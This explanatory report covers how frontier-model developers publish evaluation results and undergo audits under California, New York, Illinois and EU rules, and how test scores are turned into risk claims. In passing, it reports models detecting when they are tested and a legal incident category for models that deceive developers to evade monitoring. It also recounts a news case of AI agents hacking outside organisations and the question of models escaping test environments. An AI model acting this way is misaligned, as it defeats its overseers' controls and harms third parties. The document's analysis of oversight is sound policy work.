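# Published evaluation results and third-party audits as disclosure tools in foundation-model regulation

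## The kinds of evidence and what disclosure is meant to achieve

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. EU law calls foundation models general-purpose AI models. Those near the limit of current capability are called frontier models, which US state laws define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Regulators cannot easily inspect foundation models, so much of the law since 2024 works through disclosure. These laws make developers publish information about risk, often including their own test results, and some also require a check by someone outside the company.

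The basic form of evidence is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Some evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Others compare how people perform a task with and without the model's help. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, software tools, repeated attempts or extra training (fine-tuning). A careless tester can therefore underestimate a model's abilities. Some models also detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and this can make their behaviour in tests a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

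Developers publish a system card, also called a model card, with a new model to report their tests and safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, uses "model report" for both. A safety framework comes earlier and contains the developer's published rules on which risks to test for, which thresholds matter and what to do when a model crosses one. US state laws call it a frontier AI framework. OpenAI's framework, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises it, covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. A model in its "High" tier needs security controls and safeguards, and at "Critical" the company must halt further development until those meet a specified standard. In a risk report, a developer must state the overall level of risk from its models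 and defend that conclusion with evidence. A system card can list dozens of results and still leave the overall conclusion vague.

### Who produces the evidence and who reads it

Most published evidence is self-assessment, in which the developer tests its own model and judges its own risk. Nobody else has the same access to the model, its training or the staff who built it. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest: the company that decides whether a model is too risky to release is also competing to release it, and its safety team can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Customers, investors, researchers, journalists and regulators all read these self-assessments, often because nothing else is available.

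An audit is a systematic outside check of a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. One task is verification, which Brundage and colleagues define as confirming whether a specific claim, such as a figure for training compute, is true. Auditors also measure the company's systems and practices against a standard, and what a pass means depends on that standard. For example, a compliance audit checks whether the developer followed a law or its own safety framework, so a developer can pass by following a weak framework. Auditors may be firms or non-profits, and several US laws and bills provide for governments to license or register them as independent verification organizations. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, read the full report. The public would get a summary or a version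 with trade secrets and security-sensitive details removed, along with an assurance level, which grades how much confidence the findings deserve.

Outsiders also publish risk evaluations. In a third-party evaluation, a body outside the developer tests the model. In an external review, it judges in writing whether a developer's risk report supports its conclusion. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profits such as METR, and university researchers all do this work. These evaluations and reviews address risk directly, which a compliance audit may not, but usually with less access. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Earlier and deeper access helped the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, find safety problems before release, which developers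 then fixed. In practice, this work overlaps with auditing. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report on sabotage among the first audits at the lowest of their assurance levels.

### The case for disclosure and its limits

The argument for disclosure starts from unequal knowledge. A developer knows how it tested a model and which findings worried its staff, but the regulator, the hospital buying the software and the public do not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for emerging risks and how well their safeguards work. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of AI risk disclosure by the world's largest companies, found that most of them publicly acknowledge no AI risks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these companies are managing their risks quietly or not managing them.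 Companies that do disclose gain little credit and may invite criticism. If that is right, a careful company has little reason to disclose first, which is an argument for requiring all companies to publish.

Published evidence lets other people act. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, write that government, for example, can use it to check what it buys, design better rules, and target limited enforcement resources. McCaslin and colleagues point out that good evidence guards against too much caution as well as too little, and gives others time to prepare defences. That matters most when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download, because the release often can't be undone.

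Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the California Report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill intended partly to make safety practices more transparent. The report, published in June 2025, is guided by the idea of "trust but verify". Developers understand their own models best, so policy should draw on what they know. The case for verifying rests largely on history. Tobacco companies' internal research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies ran campaigns to cast doubt on it. ExxonMobil researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Firms in both industries held evidence that regulators needed and had a financial reason to play it down.

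Bommasani and colleagues conclude that companies should have to publish more, but that publishing is not enough. A company can distort public understanding even when evidence is available, and it cannot disclose what it has not found out. Thousands of outside evaluators are willing to look for faults, and they have a wider range of backgrounds and no commercial ties to the developer.

The historical analogy fits only partly. The tobacco and oil companies obscured firm findings, whereas AI developers mostly have uncertain findings from an immature science and publish a fair number of them. The history is therefore a good reason to require developers to disclose internal research, but it is not evidence that they are hiding a known catastrophe. Volkswagen, which McCaslin and colleagues cite for manipulating its diesel emissions tests, may be a closer parallel for a system of published test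 results, because the numbers it reported were misleading and more disclosure of the same numbers would not have helped.

Brundage and colleagues agree that outsiders need evidence but doubt that publication can supply enough of it. They argue that many safety and security details are rightly confidential and that many need an expert to interpret them. A detailed account of how a model might assist with a biological weapon could be useful to someone who wants one, and developers already withhold such details. A description of a safeguard can help an attacker get around it. They propose audits like those in finance, where an auditor reads a company's private books and publishes a conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues make a smaller proposal for system cards, in which the developer leaves out the sensitive detail, shows it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and includes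 that body's statement in the card.

The California Report partly answers the secrecy objection. Publishing information that competitors already have does a company little harm, and general facts about a risk do no harm once other models have demonstrated it. Bommasani and colleagues believe the industry discloses so little that it could say much more without giving up any security or commercial advantage. This is persuasive for test methods and sample sizes, but much less so for the contents of the most dangerous tests, where they too accept that the right reader may be a government agency or a credible auditor. How far the public should rely on a conclusion whose grounds it cannot see depends on who the auditor was and how much the auditor saw. Some scholars worry instead about "transparency washing", in which companies publish more while nothing else changes. Bommasani and colleagues reply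 that clear standards and a concrete plan for using the information reduce that danger. They thereby concede that disclosure does little unless somebody is ready to act on it.

### From a test to a published claim

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help an untrained person build a virus. It asks the model 100 virology troubleshooting questions, and the model answers 60 correctly, compared with an average of 40 for human experts. The developer then states in the system card whether the model gives novices dangerous help. This process has five steps: running the test, computing a score, inferring an ability, drawing a conclusion about risk, and publishing it. A reader who is 90% sure that each step is sound, and whose doubts are independent, should be only about 59% sure that all five are.

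A test can miss the threat it is meant to assess. For example, questions about textbook facts reveal little about whether a model can rescue a failed experiment. Weak elicitation also lowers the result, as do safeguards left on during testing, since a model that refuses half the questions will seem to know less than it does. McCaslin and colleagues observe that readers often cannot tell whether a low result reflects the model's limits or the tester's. Under their standard, developers should report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation methods.

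The score is noisy. With 100 questions, a result of 60% has a 95% margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way from the sampling of questions alone, so a rise from 54% to 60% between two models could be luck. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Tests also change between versions. OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a public benchmark on laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open-ended answers to make it harder and more realistic. The change was sensible, but a reader who did not know about it would compare the new score with scores from the multiple-choice version.

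The next step is to infer an ability, such as "expert-level skill at virology troubleshooting", from the score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats validity as a property of this inference, not of the test. On this account, the tester has to state what the score should show, specify the conditions under which it would show that, and narrow the claim where evidence for those conditions is lacking. The conditions can fail even for an established benchmark. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests, and found that no single underlying trait accounted for the responses of the models studied. The total score therefore does not measure a single trait of "harmful refusal". In the virology example, the 60% may reflect both recall of published protocols and diagnostic skill, and the meaning of "better than experts"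 depends on who the experts were and whether they were answering within their own specialty.

Moving from ability to risk is probably the weakest step. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a set of exam questions measures neither. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) traces the chains of proxies behind safety scores and finds links that benchmark designers assume without justifying. One trial has tested the step from ability to risk in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus frontier models with their safety classifiers off. Frontier models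 were already outscoring experts on biology benchmarks, but 4 of the 77 participants with AI help completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

The AI help may still have been useful. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models it used are more than a year old. The trial is still strong evidence that a benchmark score cannot replace a measurement of risk. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences, participants struggled to get accurate answers out of them, and both groups rated YouTube their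 most helpful resource, a fact that no set of benchmark questions would have revealed.

The way a developer publishes a sound result can make it misleading or hard to check. The developer can report results only for the model with its safeguards in place, which looks less dangerous than the same model once someone has bypassed them. It can redact the passage on which the conclusion depends. More often, it leaves out much of the method. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies tend to disclose evaluations but give limited detail on how they ran them and whether outsiders took part.

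### A short history

Model cards were originally much shorter than they are now. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections, running from model details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. Its examples were a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments, and it focused mainly on fairness. Commercial face recognition had failed on darker-skinned women, and buyers had no document that would have warned them, so the card was to break down results by group. Dangerous capabilities were added through a political agreement in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accepted the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). One was to publish a report with each significant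 new model, including tests for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". That commitment covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intended all eight to last until regulation replaced them.

Nine more companies had joined by July 2024, but nobody had set up a way to monitor them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple, the last to sign, lowest at 13%. Only the reporting commitment required publication, so a company with a low score may have done the work without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues could not distinguish such companies from those that had not done the work. Binding rules were arriving by then. In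 2024 California passed AB 2013, on the data used to train generative AI, and the EU AI Act entered into force. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models followed in 2025, as did California's SB 53, which sets duties on safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois has since become the first US state to require annual outside audits, beginning in 2028.

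## What the law requires developers to publish and have checked

As of December 2026, the main legal duties to publish evidence about frontier models come from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. The United States has no equivalent federal statute. The three state laws share so much wording that *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a briefing on the Illinois law by the law firm DLA Piper, treats them as an emerging national standard. The EU's approach instead has developers report mainly to a regulator and publish less.

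| Law | Who must comply | What the public gets | What only the authorities get | Outside check | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500m revenue | Safety framework; report with each new model | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | None required | $1m per violation | January 2026 |
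| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | None required | $1m, then $3m for each repeat | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | As in California | Annual compliance audit | $1m, then $3m for each repeat | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models; fuller duties for those with systemic risk | Summary of training content; under the Code, some summaries of frameworks and model reports | Technical documentation; full frameworks and model reports; incident reports | Under the Code, independent evaluators, with exceptions | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

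### California's template

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) supplied the wording that the other two states adapted. It covers any frontier developer, defined as one that has trained or started to train a frontier model. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computing threshold. Only large frontier developers, whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must report test results. A well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few customers therefore has to publish little beyond basic product information.

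The reporting duties also cover only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A developer can therefore comply without publishing anything about discrimination, privacy or the effects of chatbots on children. The definition also excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form, so a developer could argue that a high score on a test of published biology is no evidence of catastrophic risk.

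Large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports. The framework describes how the company approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of third parties to assess risk, the security of its model weights and the dangers of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps the company took to follow its framework. The company can publish this information in a system card instead of a separate report.

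The law asks developers for "summaries" but does not ask for the details of method that McCaslin and colleagues want them to report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), told legislators that the bill set no specific standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so.

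The law is stricter about honesty than about detail. A large developer must follow its published framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. No frontier developer may make such statements about catastrophic risk from its models. A statement made in good faith is lawful if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only California's attorney general can sue a large developer for violations, with penalties of up to $1 million each. The White House commitments of 2023, by contrast, were unenforceable. A system card that reported a reassuring test and left out an alarming one might qualify as misleading, though a court would have to decide how much a developer may lawfully omit.

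Developers report some evidence only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries may cover a company's most capable systems, since developers often use models internally before selling them. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but legislators made them confidential in response to opposition.

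Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count, so outsiders would learn of a worrying test result of that kind through the transparency report, if at all. The California Legislature exempted the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from public-records requests. From January 2027, the office must report anonymised, aggregated information about incidents to the legislature and the governor each year.

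Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but the law does not assign anyone to review the redactions.

California also considered requiring annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. *SB 53*, an earlier bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes audits that would have begun in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. By September 2025 legislators had removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported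 the bill, along with a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups, including TechNet, opposed it unless amended. The committee warned that some of these positions might not reflect the final text, because groups might not have had time to update them after the last amendments.

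### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Hochul objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

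The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's computing and revenue thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk, two public documents and grounds for redaction. Its definitions contain neither a threshold of 100 people for catastrophic risk nor a restriction to models whose computing cost exceeds $100 million, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) states that New York uses both.

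A few differences between the New York and California laws could still affect what developers disclose. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California's law does not include those words. Developers in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A developer that wants to report internal-use risks less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The department has broad rulemaking authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so New York may be better placed than California to specify what developers' summaries must contain, though it is unclear whether it will.

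New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. However, the amendments appear to have weakened the state's access to evidence. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original Act would have let the public see a redacted safety protocol and the attorney general read the full one. The amended Act's sections on publication and reporting give no official the right to read the full protocol.

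### What the EU's regulator sees and what the public sees

The EU AI Act's duties for foundation models are mainly in Articles 53 and 55, neither of which requires providers to publish test results. Article 53 covers providers of general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. Providers must keep technical documentation that the European Commission's AI Office can request, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group, which is a tenth of the US states' threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic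 risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide that the European Commission released on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards its Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. That chapter covers the obligations in Article 55, and the Commission offers two others, on transparency and copyright, as a way to comply with Article 53. Most of the relevant providers have signed the code, and those that haven't can show compliance by other means.

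Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and a model report, which sets out the risk assessment and safeguards for a particular model. The public may receive much less. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories should publish high-level summaries of both documents when needed to reduce risks, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish and to justify what they withhold. The laws partly complement each other when a company sells in both places, because Europeans can read the transparency report that California requires and the AI Office can see details that no US state receives.

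The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices. Developers must give these evaluators adequate access, for example to the model's internal activity, its written chain of reasoning, and versions with the fewest safeguards. Most outside evaluators have had much less access than this, only that of an ordinary user.

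Two exceptions could each remove much of the requirement for outside evaluation. A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model has been shown to be comparably safe to an earlier one, or if it cannot secure qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exception replaces a new outside test with a comparison, so a mistake about the earlier model can carry over to its successor. The second depends on the supply of qualified evaluators, which is small. Readers of a model report should therefore check which exception the developer used and, if it was the second, how it searched for evaluators.

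In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories also recognise that they will often need to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. The standard can therefore rise as testing improves, without a new law. But a developer and the AI Office can disagree about what counts as state of the art, and neither the Act nor the Code settles every such dispute in advance.

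The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce risk, issue fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that would be $600 million. A first violation in any of the three US states would cost the same company at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue.

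The Commission still prefers to start with a technical discussion with the provider, but it has begun to use its formal powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than thirty.

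The EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. It had judged the documents that the two companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (Euronews, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The case also tests the reach of the EU AI Act. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

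By November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including the number of incidents and how they had changed their risk assessments in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also reports an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories urged the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. This criticism is fair, because the AI Office can demand a document far more easily than it can repeat the test described in it.

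### The Illinois audit

The Illinois audit requirement comes from SB 315, which passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois enacted the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of the publication duties in California and New York law. It also requires large developers to provide their summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This could make it easier for researchers to collect results across companies and notice when a figure changes, although a machine-readable summary can still be vague.

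The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The text gives no separate start date for the transparency report, so it appears to be due from 2027. Large developers would then have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois would not require until 2028. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the report among the duties that begin in 2028. The difference may not matter much in practice, because California already requires both the framework and the report.

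A large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Section 10 covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The audit does not have to cover incident reporting or whistleblowers because those rules are elsewhere.

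The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Frontier AI safety has no agreed standards comparable to those for auditing financial statements, and the Act doesn't say what auditors should use instead.

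The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. The developer can impose security conditions, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises, take no copies and limit notes. These conditions are reasonable for a description of how to defeat a safeguard, but they would be more troubling for ordinary records, because an auditor who cannot keep evidence will find it harder to defend an unwelcome finding.

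The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10. If there were material deviations, the auditor describes and explains them and makes any recommendations for improvement. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has designated senior staff to carry out its duties and given them enough power to do so. This may be the most revealing part for a reader, because a company can have an excellent written policy even if its safety team cannot delay a release.

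The report must also include details that help readers judge the audit: the auditor's methodology, the nature of the information it reviewed, the personnel involved, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed those conflicts. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. The Act does not require an assurance level of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose, so readers will have to work out from the methodology whether the auditor interviewed staff and examined records or mainly read policies.

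The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The auditor does not have to write or approve the summary, so readers have reason to compare it with the report, particularly where the auditor describes deviations. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first public report could appear much later than January 2028, when the duty to hire an auditor starts.

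As in California, the developer makes and justifies its own redactions, and the permitted redactions follow California's list. The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

State officials may see no more of the report than the public does. According to DLA Piper, no provision gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted version. The Act lets the agency and the attorney general request access to the report, but only "with redactions". But it also exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from freedom-of-information requests. The Illinois General Assembly evidently expected that the state might sometimes hold one, but did not specify how the state would get it. A developer might hand it over voluntarily, or the attorney general might obtain it in a lawsuit, but the Act guarantees neither.

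This gap weakens the audit as an enforcement tool. An auditor might find that a company released a model before completing a test that its framework requires. If the company redacted the test's name and purpose on security grounds, the attorney general would see that the auditor had found a deviation, but might not be able to tell whether the deviation was a late form or a missing assessment of biological weapons risk. An honest justification for the redaction would help, and the ban on misleading statements gives the company a reason to write one. But the auditor is the only outsider with a clear right to see the full evidence, and the Act does not require the auditor to alert the state.

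The attorney general can seek the same penalties as in New York. Violations include failing to have the audit done or to follow the company's own framework. An unfavourable report is not itself a violation, but it could give the attorney general a detailed account of one. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

The audit requirement could also influence a future federal law. All three states allow developers to meet some or all of their duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. Illinois also requires the standard to include independent audits at least as strict as its own. Those audits must cover both the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its reporting of critical safety incidents. Illinois describes its own audit less broadly.

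### Proposals to approve auditors

Illinois leaves developers to find an auditor who meets its conditions. Several other proposals would have a government decide who is qualified to do the work. The "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft from two members of Congress, would have the federal government license and oversee independent verification organizations, which large frontier developers would hire to perform audits. DLA Piper also describes a recently enacted Virginia law, SB 384 (HB 797 in some sources). It directs state officials to evaluate whether a system of such organizations would be feasible and what effect it would have, but it does not require anyone to undergo an audit.

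In their 2025 texts, California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and the state's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol in a new state register.

Licensing has a clear advantage over the Illinois approach because a government can revoke the licence of an auditor who passes everyone, whereas in Illinois the main check on auditors is their reputation. But a licensing body needs to know what a good audit looks like, and that knowledge is scarce because auditors have completed so few. Strict entry rules written too early could leave developers choosing between two or three large firms that are good at documentation but know little about models. Virginia's decision to study the question first therefore seems sensible, although it delays any benefit.

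### Checking compliance and checking danger

A developer can pass the Illinois audit even if its model is dangerous. For example, a company's framework might allow release if the model scores below 80% on a set of virology questions. If the model scores 75% and the company releases it, the auditor confirms that staff ran the test, recorded the result correctly and followed the release rule, and so reports substantial compliance. But if the testers did little to elicit the model's best performance, a determined user might get much better results from it. The auditor could mention this, but the Act does not require the auditor to assess whether 80% was a sensible threshold or whether the test measured the right ability.

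A second company might promise in its framework to run a laboratory trial with novices before each release. If it skips the trial for a modest and probably harmless model, it may face a penalty, and the auditor must report the deviation if it is material. Its audit report will then look worse than the first company's, even though its rules were better. This gives lawyers a reason to advise clients to promise little, in loose terms. Publishing the frameworks works against this incentive because anyone can compare them, and a company that weakens its rules must publish a justification. How well this works depends on whether journalists, customers and regulators read the frameworks as closely as the audit results.

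The Illinois audit may indirectly address how dangerous a model is. Section 10 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who checks compliance with the whole section has grounds to ask whether the evidence supports what the developer published. If a system card said a model could not help novices and internal tests suggested that it could, a careful auditor could hardly report compliance. However, the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest but optimistic statement can still comply, and an auditor looking only for misstatements has no duty to run new tests.

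The EU Code's rule on external evaluators comes closer to checking whether a model is dangerous, because the evaluators assess it for systemic risk. A provision before the Massachusetts Senate would require more frequent checks, with independent risk evaluations at least every 120 days. The short interval is appealing because developers release new models every few months, and an annual audit may describe a model that most customers have stopped using.

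Frequent risk evaluations would also be much harder to do well. An auditor checking compliance can compare a company's records with its written rules, and two competent auditors should often agree. Evaluators have no similarly settled way to decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. The laboratory work in the trial by Hong and colleagues would take up nearly half of a 120-day cycle, not counting recruitment and analysis. Evaluators working to that timetable would probably rely on benchmarks instead. A law could reasonably require compliance audits every year and deeper risk evaluations when a developer releases a substantially more capable model, but none of the three state laws requires both.

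## Testing a model and writing up the result

The three state laws require developers to summarise their risk assessments but give little detail on what a good summary contains. The most detailed guidance so far is STREAM, a proposed standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues developed it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version has 28 items in six groups. For each test in a system card, the developer earns half a point on an item for giving a stated minimum of information and a full point for giving everything the item asks for.

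| Group | What the developer should state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 items) | The ability tested and the threat it bears on; which scores would be strong evidence for or against that ability; a sample question and answer | A score means little without knowing which harm it relates to and how hard the questions were |
| Construction and grading (9) | Number of questions; answer format and scoring rule; who wrote and checked the answer key; for human graders, their qualifications, method and agreement; for AI graders, the model, its instructions and any check against other graders | Short tests are noisy, multiple choice can give away the answer, and graders make mistakes. AI graders can favour models from their own family |
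| Elicitation (3) | Exact model version; active safeguards and attempts to get round them; prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget | A low score may reflect a weak model or a weak test |
| Performance (3) | Average or best score; margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions | A gap between two scores may be luck, and one dangerous answer can matter more than the average |
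| Baseline (5) | Who the human participants were, how they scored, and their time, resources and incentives; or why there were none and what replaces them | A score of 60% could be alarming or trivial |
| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and its evidence; results that would have changed it; expected near-term progress; time staff had to consider the results before release; notable disagreements | Readers can judge whether the tests could have led to a different decision |

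Some of the 28 items are alternatives, so no single test has to meet them all. The information must appear in the card itself, because readers should be able to find the evidence in one place. A human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper does not count.

STREAM grades only the reporting of a test, so a developer could score well with a badly designed test if it described the test fully enough for readers to spot the flaws. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a general format for reporting language-model tests, warns that developers may present complete documentation as proof of a rigorous evaluation. Official guidance is broader and less demanding. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED) and supported by several governments' AI safety institutes, asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, its method, the system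 configuration and the uncertainty.

### Naming the harm and choosing the tasks

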